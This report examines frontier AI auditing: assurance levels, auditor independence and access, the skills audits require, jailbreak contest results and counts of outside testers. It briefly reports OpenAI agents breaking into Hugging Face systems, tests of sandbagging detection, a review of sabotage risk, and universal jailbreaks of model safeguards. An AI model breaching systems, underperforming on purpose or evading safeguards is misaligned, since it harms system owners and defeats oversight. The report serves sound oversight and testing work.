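# How many people can actually audit a frontier AI system

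## What an audit of a frontier AI system is

An audit of a frontier AI system is a check of its developer's safety claims by an outside party who gets to see some of the evidence behind them. A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model, together with the software around it, that performs at or within about a year of the best available level. The developers are the small number of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train these models. A developer usually publishes a system card with a new model, describing the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. The card may claim, for example, that the model gives little useful help to someone planning a cyberattack, or that thieves would struggle to copy its weights, which are the numbers set during training that hold what the model has learned. Most readers have to take such claims on trust because the developer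 holds the evidence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a frontier AI system in two parts. Using "deep, secure access to non-public information", outsiders verify whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and they evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need the standards because a company can make claims that are true but too weak to be informative. If a company claims only that it thought about safety before launch, people learn little when an auditor confirms it. The standard might be the company's own published policy, a law, or the best practice in the industry.

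This definition comes from people who want audits to happen. The paper has 48 authors, several of them from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that already test models professionally. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to run policy research at OpenAI. In January 2026 he launched a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), to argue for outside audits of the leading companies (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute is "not trying to be the auditors exactly". The paper concedes that frontier AI auditing, as defined there, did not yet exist at the time of writing.

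In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard existed for a rigorous audit. Less than three months later, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) had agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). From January 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

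Outside testing of any kind is only a few years old. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), dates the institute's evaluation work to November 2023, when it was called the AI Safety Institute (it changed its name in February 2025). In its first year, UK AISI tested four large language models from major companies, ran several pre-release tests, and signed a memorandum of understanding with its US counterpart, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In 2024, nine countries and the European Commission formed an informal network of such institutes. Developers took part voluntarily, negotiated terms with each tester separately, and mostly kept those terms confidential.

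### Audits and their neighbours

An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or tends to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses several kinds. In automated tests, the model answers questions and a second model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a long task, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer. In uplift studies, researchers compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Light automated tests take a few days, and the most thorough work takes several weeks. AISI judged the science too young for anyone to certify a system as safe based on these results.

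In red-teaming, skilled people try to make a system fail or misbehave so that the developer can fix the weaknesses they find. At UK AISI, experts in a field either probe the steps of a set scenario or start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model will go. This gives a deeper view than automated testing but covers less, and testers usually try each scenario only once. A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but testers can conclude much less from a failed one, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

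Developers do both kinds of work on their own models, often with more computing power and better access to the models' internals than any outsider gets. This internal testing can be very good, but Brundage and colleagues do not count it as auditing, even when the company has an internal audit department that is somewhat independent of its product teams.

At the other extreme, some groups grade what companies publish. AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and the AI Safety Index have scored developers' public safety frameworks. These graders can show that a policy is vague or missing, but they cannot tell from the published text whether staff followed a policy.

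Suppose a developer says it tested a model for hacking ability and released it only after the model passed a set limit. An evaluator would run new hacking tests. A red-teamer would try to get the released product to write working attack code. A grader would read the developer's policy and note whether it names a limit. An auditor would re-run a sample of the developer's tests, check that the tested model is the one customers now use, read the record of the release decision, and interview the people who made it. An audit therefore normally includes evaluations and red-teaming, but it also assesses the developer's conduct, which neither can do alone.

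People often confuse evaluations with audits. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a "double-blind" test of a small Gemini model, with AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute among its partners. The test ran inside sealed hardware, so that Google could not see the questions and the testers could not see the weights. This was technically impressive, and MINT Research called it an audit. By the definition above it was an evaluation, because it measured how one model responded to harmful requests and did not examine Google's safety decisions.

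### Why the company is the thing to audit

Brundage and colleagues argue against auditing models one at a time, though it would be simpler, because a finding can be correct about one model and still mislead people about the company that built it. They call this mistake an abstraction error and describe four ways of making it.

A developer has many models at once, including research versions, custom versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the flagship may miss the riskiest one. The developer can also change a system's behaviour after the audit without changing the model, by adding a tool or loosening a filter. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may carry out the same work in pieces once it runs as part of an automated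 agent. An auditor may also overlook the risk of theft. A company may guard its public service well but its training computers badly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model with none of the safeguards that the auditor tested. At least two frontier developers have already had AI research stolen.

Some of the risk does not come from released products. Staff may use a powerful model internally for months before the public sees it, or managers may waive a safety check to meet a launch date. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses the same shift from model to organisation. Apollo Research's earlier *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* takes a similarly broad view, listing five kinds of audit: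 of the AI system, its training design, deployment plans, security, and governance.

The argument seems right, but it is hard to put into practice. Brundage and his co-authors knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture, and they found that many company claims were too vague for anyone to verify. A verdict on a whole company also depends more on judgement than a test score does, so the company has more room to dispute it. Brundage and his co-authors accept that audits of single systems will continue, and they ask auditors to state plainly how little such an audit shows about the rest of the company.

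### Levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The scale is easiest to understand in terms of what a reader must still take on faith at each level.

| Level | Length of the work | What auditors can see | A conclusion they could reach | What readers still take on faith |
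|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from the outside, its written reasoning, a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing gave no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Most of what the company told the auditors |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the internal workings, samples of training logs, incident records, staff in several departments | The company's test results hold up on re-running, and staff followed the release rule for this model | That the samples were typical and the company was not deceiving anyone |
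| AAL-3, high | Several years | All the internal workings of every model, training data, computing records, any decision | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks |

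As the levels rise, the auditor's access goes from black-box (inputs and outputs only) through grey-box (some of the internal workings) to white-box (all of the internal workings, including the weights). The kinds of error that auditors can catch change too. At AAL-1 and AAL-2 they can find mistakes and sloppiness, and at AAL-2 they can also find favourable results that the company picked from a larger set, but at neither level are they likely to find deliberate fraud. An AAL-1 report therefore supports the company's claims only if the reader assumes the company is honest, which a sceptic would not. AAL-4 is meant for cases where that assumption can't be made, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

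In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice. One of the first examples was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage. METR examined the company's methods, test results and descriptions of the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other industries would not call work of this depth an audit. They include it because it is still better than self-assessment. That choice is reasonable but generous, and it explains how they can count early audits while holding that auditing in the full sense does not exist.

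They expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of 2026, given investment in methods and in ways to protect company secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They tentatively expected these levels in early and late 2027 respectively, and only if serious spending began soon. They estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, "with very high uncertainty". For the top two levels they guessed several million dollars a year, which looks low for AAL-4, where several separate teams would inspect the same company without notice.

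### The four conditions

An auditor needs competence, access, independence and standing. Competence is the skill to find what is wrong, and access is the chance to look for it. Independence is freedom from pressure by the company. Standing is the recognised right to choose one's own tests, reach one's own conclusion and report it. Having more of one does not make up for lacking another, as some hypothetical but ordinary cases show.

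A skilled red-teamer on a developer's own staff sees more than almost any outsider but lacks the independence an audit requires. Apollo Research points out that even in a well-meaning company, internal auditors may be too lenient because they don't want colleagues to think they are slowing things down.

An academic who tests the model through a public account is independent and may be highly competent, but lacks sufficient access. The academic sees the same filtered product as any customer and often cannot tell whether the provider changed the model during the study. Faults found this way are as real as those an insider finds, but the academic cannot establish that a fault is absent or that the company ran the tests it describes.

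A contractor whom the developer pays and whose contract forbids publication lacks standing, because the contractor may not publicly state a conclusion. The fee also raises a question of independence, but even if money did not influence the contractor, the public would see only what the developer chose to release. An auditor can keep details confidential and still have standing. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors give the full report to the board and publish a shorter version, as long as the auditor attests that the summary is fair.

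People already disagree about where legitimate secrecy ends. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and giving them the right to publish. Anthropic could still redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but it could not cut a finding merely for being unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a first offer containing such a reservation had "already lost the game in terms of safety".

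An auditor's standing can also be partial. In the summer of 2026, three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises for METR after the company's AI agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They read through roughly 1,300 transcripts, published what they found, and could speak freely about the incident. But MINT Research reported that the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training, so the likely cause was outside their review.

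Last, under a voluntary arrangement, a developer can refuse a government tester access to a model. The tester may have excellent staff, no commercial ties and full authority to report, but it would still lack the access it needs. Strong standing would help, because the tester could at least publish the refusal. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds something without good reason, as auditors in other fields do.

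These people are all competent, but a large accounting firm with no AI specialists would lack the competence to audit a frontier AI system. Even if a developer gave the firm every document and full rights to publish, it would not know which test results to doubt.

The accounting firm could hire specialists, and most real audits would have to work that way. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to bring in subcontractors for subjects such as biological weapons or computer security, and to take responsibility for the whole result. Chiodo is stricter. He told Krywko that an audit team must have every role the development team has, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. That may be more than a three-week AAL-1 audit needs, but a much narrower team probably could not audit a whole company.

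Counting the people who can audit a frontier system therefore also means counting the complete teams they could form. Ten biosecurity experts can't form a team without someone who can read training logs, someone who can test defences against theft, and someone who can question managers about a release decision. The scarcest of these skills limits the number of teams. Some of the conditions don't apply to every member. A recent employee of the developer would be too close to the company to lead, but could still do a narrow technical job under an independent lead auditor. Fewer audits are also possible at higher levels of assurance, since a single small team can complete an AAL-1 audit, while AAL-4 would need several separately chosen teams for one company.

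## What skills an audit takes and how rare they are

The scarcest skill an audit requires limits how many teams can do one. A competent auditor can tell a true safety claim from a false one when the evidence is available, and can judge how much it means to have searched for problems and found none. Outsiders find this competence very hard to check, because a weak tester and a strong tester who both find nothing will write much the same report.

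Brundage and colleagues say an audit requires at least "deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security, and governance", with specialists added for subjects such as biological weapons. In practice that means about seven skills, which people learn in very different places.

### The skills

An evaluator has to get the model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation. A model takes a test through the software around it, which includes its starting instructions, the tools it can use, and the loop that lets it check its work and try again. If the evaluator sets this up badly, the model scores low, which makes a claim that it is too weak to be dangerous look true. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes how staff spent two weeks improving the set-up around one leading model, which raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage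 points. To reach a 25% success rate, the improved set-up needed only about 13% as much text processing as an unimproved one. Poor elicitation favours the developer whenever the claim is that a model can't do something, and evaluators can't detect it from the results alone.

Building valid tests is a separate skill. A test is valid if it measures what the tester cares about under conditions close to real use. A quiz on virology facts, for instance, may reveal little about whether a model can help someone whose experiment has just failed. Auditors also need the developer's promise not to train on the questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding marker text to the test set so that auditors can later check whether a model was trained on the set.

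Adversarial testing needs people who can invent attacks, because newer models increasingly resist known attacks, but dedicated people still find new ones. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), UK AISI's US counterpart, gives this as a main reason for using human attackers.

Few people can interpret a model's internals, and their methods are still unreliable. UK AISI instructed models to do badly on purpose and tested two ways of detecting it. One was to read the models' outputs and written reasoning. The other was to use a probe, a small classifier that detects signs of deliberate underperformance in a model's internal activity. On small models, the probes worked at every level of difficulty, while reading the outputs and reasoning worked less well as the tasks got harder. Both methods lost accuracy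 on a larger model doing a long task with tools. Specialists therefore need to know when a probe's results can't be trusted, which is probably harder to learn than how to build one.

Writing the tests and grading the answers takes expertise in biology and cybersecurity. People with doctorates or similar experience scored only about 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry on UK AISI's open-ended questions. The institute graded laboratory instructions written by a model on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means an essential component is missing. Its staff then checked the scale by having selected instructions carried out in a laboratory, so the work takes laboratory experience as well as a degree. The hardest cyber tasks normally require more than ten years of professional experience, and writing them presumably requires about as much. In biosecurity, the answer key may be dangerous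 to publish, which makes it harder for newcomers to learn from good examples.

Information security is the best supplied of the seven skills. Companies have long hired penetration testers, who break into a client's systems to find weaknesses before attackers do. These testers know how someone might steal model weights, but they may not know how someone could tamper with training data to change what a model does later. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to make sure that the two kinds of security work leave no gaps between them.

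Somebody also has to judge how the company governs itself, including whether managers followed the release policy, whether staff could object, and whether a document that ought to exist is missing. Auditors in finance and aviation do this professionally, though they sometimes do it badly. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the manufacturer was doing too much of its own checking and commercial pressure overrode safety. An experienced auditor from one of those fields could bring the method to AI, but almost nobody has practised it there because outsiders have so rarely assessed a frontier developer's safety culture.

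Nobody has all seven skills, mostly because learning them all would take too long. A doctorate with laboratory experience and a decade in computer security fill most of a career, and neither teaches how to question a board. Elicitation and adversarial testing also need constant practice because the models change every few months. Someone who was excellent at both in 2024 and then spent two years on corporate governance would have to relearn much of what they knew.

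### Whether the skill is scarce or only unused

Adversarial testing is the one skill with decent public data on how ability varies between people, because companies and institutes have run large contests in it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two contests that tested filters around its Claude model. In a two-month bounty programme, the company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets past the safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions. It then opened an improved version of the filters to public testing for a week in February 2025, using eight questions about chemical weapons.

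In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and UK AISI ran a larger contest on AI agents. Gray Swan (2025) and a later paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), report the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a follow-up by the same company. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) covers a ten-day contest that the security firms HackerOne and Hack The Box held in September 2025.

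| Contest | Participants | Effort | Successes | How concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bounty | 183 active | About 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak | Nobody succeeded |
| Anthropic public challenge | 339 | Over 300,000 chats, about 3,700 hours | Four passed all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak | About 1% of participants passed |
| Gray Swan and UK AISI agent contest | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts | About 62,000 | Top ten had at least 14% of successes |
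| HackerOne and Hack The Box | 217 active, of 504 registered | 11 tasks | About 98% solved the opening task, 34% the last | No figure for the leaders |
| Gray Swan follow-up | 464 | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 | Top 50 had about 88% of successes |

Some of these numbers are less reliable than they look. The bounty hours come from the research paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which gives a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 and warns that participants may have overstated their time. Anthropic counts 339 participants in the public challenge, exactly the number who passed the first question, so the count probably leaves out people who failed it, which would put the true success rate below 1%. On the other hand, contestants had an automatic grader that told them at once whether an answer counted, which real attackers would not have. The "participant" with the universal jailbreak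 was a team of two.

The 14% for the agent contest is a minimum. It is the sum of the top ten's published scores, 8,955 successes, divided by the contest total. If that total includes repeats, the top ten's share of distinct successes was larger. The rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* also capped scores by letting a person score only once for each scenario on each model. Five people tied at 924, which is exactly 44 scenarios times 21 models. They had probably succeeded at every scenario on every model, so the ranking can't show how much further ahead they might have finished without the cap.

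In the follow-up contest, the top 50 participants, about 11% of the field, produced about 88% of the successes and made about 88% of the attempts. Dziemian and colleagues take the share of successes to mean that a small number of skilled participants had an outsized influence. They may be right, but persistence explains these figures at least as well as skill does. If the top 50 had been much more skilled than the rest, their share of successes should have been higher than their share of attempts.

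The same paper has better evidence that this talent is rare. It identifies five families of attacks that worked across several scenarios with hardly any change. In four of them, a single participant had written every attack. The most widely useful of the five worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Hundreds of people were working on the same problems for the same prizes, and very few found an approach that general.

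The skill looks rarer when the defences are stronger. Nearly everyone active in the HackerOne contest got past the simplest safeguard, and about a third got past the hardest. Only about one in a hundred beat Anthropic's filters. Many people can break a weakly defended model, but auditors of frontier developers will increasingly face well-defended ones.

Some of this rare ability seems to be going unused. The ten leaders in the agent contest each won between about $2,600 and $9,300, and the organisers offered them fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. Employers would be unlikely to recruit this way if they believed they already knew everyone worth hiring. Still, excelling in the contest shows only that someone might fill one role on an audit team. Contestants could not use automated tools, saw no company records, and did not have to explain what a failed attack meant.

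### How long an expert needs

The time an expert needs to find a weakness is a rough measure of how much skilled labour a test requires. UK AISI tested how well two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, resisted requests about biological misuse. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The later system took about 40 times as long, more than seven hours, and required an entirely new attack. By the end of 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

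The improvement was uneven. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI says one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. The institute also found that basic, widely available attacks worked on some recent systems, while others resisted for many hours. How hard a model was to break depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into its defences, and on which subjects. More capable models were not reliably harder to break.

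More recently, in May 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This figure can't simply be added to the earlier trend, because the earlier comparison was about biology, not cyberattacks. It does show that UK AISI could still break a developer's newest defences in less than a working day, even on a subject the developer was working hard to protect.

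These times are much shorter than the crowd's. Anthropic's bounty participants put in thousands of hours and found no universal jailbreak, and participants in the public challenge took about 3,700 hours to find one. The comparison is too loose to calculate a ratio from, because the systems were different, UK AISI works in partnership with the companies, and the bounty prototype refused so many harmless requests that it might not have been practical to release. But the gap is so large that a few specialists can probably do things that hundreds of motivated contestants mostly can't.

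Testers also define success in different ways, so it is hard to see a clear trend. The Anthropic bounty required detailed answers to all ten questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a follow-up study of the filters, counts an attack as a high-risk weakness if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions, with at least half the score that an unguarded model would get. Its red-teamers report how long each attack took them to develop. FAR.AI, a research organisation, now measures the effort in money. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares what it would cost an attacker to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. If testers settled on one such measure, readers could compare one generation of models with the next.

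Better safeguards make the shortage of testers worse. When a weakness took 10 minutes to find, even a mediocre tester would probably have found it. If finding it takes seven hours, a tester who stops after an afternoon will report a clean result on a system that a better or more patient tester would have broken. Testers also have to repeat the work for each subject and after each repair. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the GPT-5.5 test, and UK AISI could not confirm how well the final version held up because the version it received had a configuration problem.

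### Recruiting from universities

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found a shortage of people able to do this work. Since then the contests have given employers a way to spot adversarial testers, and UK AISI has tested more than 30 frontier systems, so more people have had practice. But the shortage continues. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described a "small pool of technical experts" and suggested exceptions to the usual conflict-of-interest rules because of it.

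Brundage and colleagues see universities as the quickest source of more auditors. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors already have many of the technical skills, they argue, and could use the extra income and experience. These researchers are also more likely than former company staff to have no financial stake in the result. They would also need training in how to audit. Some are afraid to do the work, because a researcher who attacks a commercial model may break its terms of use and lose the account, or face legal action. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for researchers who test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly.

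Part of the skill arguably comes only from working on unreleased models, which few academics see. Most outside evaluators get the same access as ordinary customers, and very few have looked inside a frontier model or read a developer's training logs. A person can't learn what a normal incident record looks like without seeing several. Small practical skills, such as noticing that the developer has supplied the wrong configuration, are also hard to learn from a textbook.

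The reply is strongest for company records and much weaker for testing. In the 2025 agent contest, members of the public attacked several models that had not yet been released and appeared under code names. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before launch, though they were trying out real uses, not auditing. Universities can also practise on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. UK AISI estimated that these models were four to eight months behind the best closed models at the end of 2025. That is close enough to learn elicitation and much of the work on internals, although UK AISI's own probes did worse on a larger model than on small ones.

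A university could train a good test-builder or red-teamer without much help from developers, but not someone to judge a release decision at a frontier company, because the material needed for that training is inside the company. Developers could fix that by letting trainees join real audits in junior roles.

### Credentials and box-ticking

Brundage and colleagues want the field to set up an accreditation programme for auditors. Its basic tier would certify knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Above that, a person could earn endorsements in specialities such as evaluating capabilities, information security or biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation too, based on their qualified staff and quality controls. People without credentials, such as contest winners and graduate students, could still do limited technical jobs on an audit.

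The suggested endorsements cover most of the seven skills but not judging a company's governance, although the same paper insists that auditors examine the whole company. The omission may not be deliberate, since the list only gives examples, but fewer people have practised this skill at a frontier developer than any of the others. AEF-1, an existing standard for AI evaluations, does not fill the gap either. It covers matters such as conflicts of interest, limits on access and restrictions on publishing, so an evaluator could meet all its terms and still do the work badly.

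People may learn to pass a credential's exam without gaining the skills it is meant to test. Brundage and colleagues raise the same problem for audit standards generally, citing Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it directly. They add that traditional standards take years to revise while AI changes in months. An exam could go out of date quickly, judging by UK AISI's figures. A red-teaming test based on the earlier system UK AISI studied would have passed anyone who could apply a published attack within 10 minutes. Six months later, that skill would have been useless against the best-defended system.

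Their remedy is an independent body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the firms auditing public companies in the United States. It could revoke credentials. It could also give a second team the same access and have it repeat an audit, or measure how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. These checks would test competence much better than an exam, but every repeated audit would need people from the same small pool as the original.

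Contests are a cheaper way to assess skill in adversarial testing. Gray Swan plans to repeat its contest regularly with new scenarios and the latest models, and a recent result in a contest like that is harder to fake than a certificate. Examiners could test elicitation skills in a similar way by giving every candidate the same model and tasks and seeing who gets the highest score out of the model. Nobody has an equally simple test for governance skills, because the right answer often depends on documents that only the company has.

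## How many people do this work, and where

Probably only a few hundred people worldwide, outside the developers, test frontier models as their main job. Brundage and colleagues made that estimate in January 2026, and believed nearly all of these people worked at a handful of specialised nonprofits and government institutes. Later figures mostly fit their estimate of the total.

The estimate of a "few hundred" people is rougher than it looks. A footnote supports it with figures for three organisations: 21 to 50 staff at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, and over 100 technical staff at UK AISI. Counting UK AISI as 100, these add up to between 136 and 170 people, so the rest would have to work at organisations for which the footnote gives no number. The figures also aren't directly comparable, because those for METR and Apollo include all staff, while UK AISI's includes only technical staff,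 who make up less than half of the institute.

An updated count should therefore separate people who test models from everyone else. Even among the testers, many could fill only one role on an audit team.

### Inside the developers

The developers' own evaluation, red-team and safeguard teams are almost certainly the largest group. Brundage and colleagues write that outside assessors generally have a fraction of a developer's staff. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have at least as many people on this work as METR employs in total, together they have at least 63 to 150. The real number is probably much higher, and Meta, Amazon and the Chinese developers would add to it.

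Getting a better number requires deciding who counts. An engineer who builds a filter to block questions about weapons works on safeguards. A researcher who trains the model to refuse those questions arguably does too, but may spend half the week making the model more useful. Depending on the definition, the total for a single company could easily vary several-fold. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at UK AISI, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that for each person working to prevent catastrophic AI risk, many more are working to advance frontier AI, but gives no ratio.

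None of these people can lead an audit of their own employer, so the total below leaves them out.

### Government bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has by far the most testers of any government body with a known headcount. In August 2025 it said it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer. By July 2026, the institute reported more than 100 technical staff on its home page.

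The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a conflicting figure of roughly 100 employees in May 2026, which is most likely the technical staff alone. If it were the total, the institute would have lost more than half its people in nine months while its technical staff grew. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already put the total at over 150 around the end of 2024.

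Some of those 100 or so people work mainly or only on the AI Security Institute's other research, which covers how to make models behave as intended, how AI could change people's opinions, and how society could become more resilient to AI. The institute does not seem to have been growing fast in the autumn of 2026. Its jobs page had eight entries in October, and at least four of them only invited people to express an interest.

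CAISI, the American centre, seems to have no official public headcount, but a comparison with UK AISI gives a rough upper limit. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff. If that refers to UK AISI's total of 250, CAISI has fewer than about 83 people. If two-fifths of them are technical, as at UK AISI, that makes at most about 33 technical staff. The share may well be higher, since a centre with so little money has less room for policy and operations staff. Transformer also says many people consider CAISI's technical talent among the strongest in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, which means getting models to do what people intend.

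The EU AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI Act, had around 85 staff at the end of 2024, by Voss's count, and only about 30 of them worked on implementing the Act. By September 2025 it had more than 125 staff. In the months before August 2026, the European Commission told a member of parliament that the office had more than 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the 40 have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so perhaps 20 to 40 people there could test a frontier model. The office's other staff include lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, and the Commission lists a unit for "Excellence in AI and Robotics".

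That growth fell behind the office's plans. In September 2025 it intended to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. Two months later it planned to hire 53 more, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. If "more than 140" is close to the true figure, the office had still not reached its first target by mid-2026. In May 2026, LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that some of the office's officials think it has too few people.

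Seven other countries belong to the international network of institutes formed in 2024: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. In July 2025 all seven announced a joint test of AI agents with Britain and the European Commission. The United States was the only network member that did not take part. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain, often set up with British help, and the New York Times adds China and India. These bodies are probably much smaller than UK AISI, which described itself in 2025 as the largest government team of its kind in the world.

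### Independent evaluators

Most private evaluators are nonprofits that specialise in one kind of risk or one method. Apollo Research mainly tests whether models deceive people, SecureBio works on biological risks, and Transluce studies models' internals. FAR.AI and Gray Swan test safeguards by attacking them. Irregular, a company, tests models' hacking abilities and defences. AVERI fits the group less clearly because it does not plan to do audits itself, so many of its staff may never test a model.

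The staff figures for METR (21 to 50) and Apollo (15 to 20) date from January 2026, and either organisation could have grown a good deal since. METR's range is so wide that it looks more like a size bracket than a count. By that range, the three investigators METR sent to OpenAI in the summer of 2026 were between 6% and 14% of METR's staff.

These groups specialise, so a developer that wants outside tests of biological, cyber and deception risks before a launch needs people from several small organisations at once. Its competitors may want the same people in the same month.

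### Adding it up

The table below lists the organisations with a published figure or at least a published comparison. For UK AISI and the AI Office, the second column is an estimate of the number of people who test models or could do so. METR and Apollo have no such split, so their whole staff appears in both columns.

| Organisation | All staff | People who test models, at most | Source and date |
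|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About 250 | 100 to 150 | Transformer, August 2025; AI Security Institute, July 2026 |
| CAISSI | Fewer than about 83 | Up to about 33 | Worked out from Transformer, July 2026 |
| EU AI Office | Over 140 | 20 to 40 | Pisonero Hernández, mid-2026 |
| METR | 21 to 50 | 21 to 50 | Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 |
| Apollo Research | 15 to 20 | 15 to 20 | Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 |
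| Sum | 426 to 543 | 156 to 293 | |

CAISSI counts as zero in the low totals because Transformer's comparison gives only an upper limit on its size. The upper figure of 150 for UK AISI is a guess. The institute has said "over 100" for most of the year and would probably say so if it had many more than 150 technical staff.

Thirteen organisations are missing from this count: SecureBio, Irregular, Transluce, FAR.AI, Gray Swan, AVERI and the seven other national institutes in the network. I assume each has between 5 and 30 people who test models, which is also a guess, based loosely on the sizes of METR and Apollo. That adds 65 to 390 people, for a total of roughly 220 to 680. The lower half of that range is more likely, because all thirteen would have to be at their maximum size to reach the top.

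So "a few hundred" still looks right, but more than half of the upper figure comes from organisations whose size is a guess. The choice of who to count matters almost as much, since counting all staff instead of testers roughly doubles the sum for the five organisations in the table.

A total like this leaves out many people who do the work. Some are at other organisations that evaluate models, such as RAND, Princeton's HAL group and Haize Labs. Others work for contractors and partners. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of how risky models are in chemistry, which it built through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Whoever wrote its questions did part of a government evaluator's work without being on a government payroll. CAISSI also takes on guest researchers, according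 to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, and UK AISI has more than £15 million in grants for outside teams. The total also omits academics, contest entrants and anyone whose work is classified.

The much larger figures in circulation cover a broader range of work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number of jobs in Britain's AI assurance industry at 12,500, but that industry checks AI products of every kind. Most of its workers have probably never had more access to a frontier developer than an ordinary customer has.

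### Budgets

CAISI's budget is about a ninth of UK AISI's, or about a sixth if a loan is counted. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer put its funding for the year at about $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that is split over two years. UK AISI gets £66 million a year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used in May.

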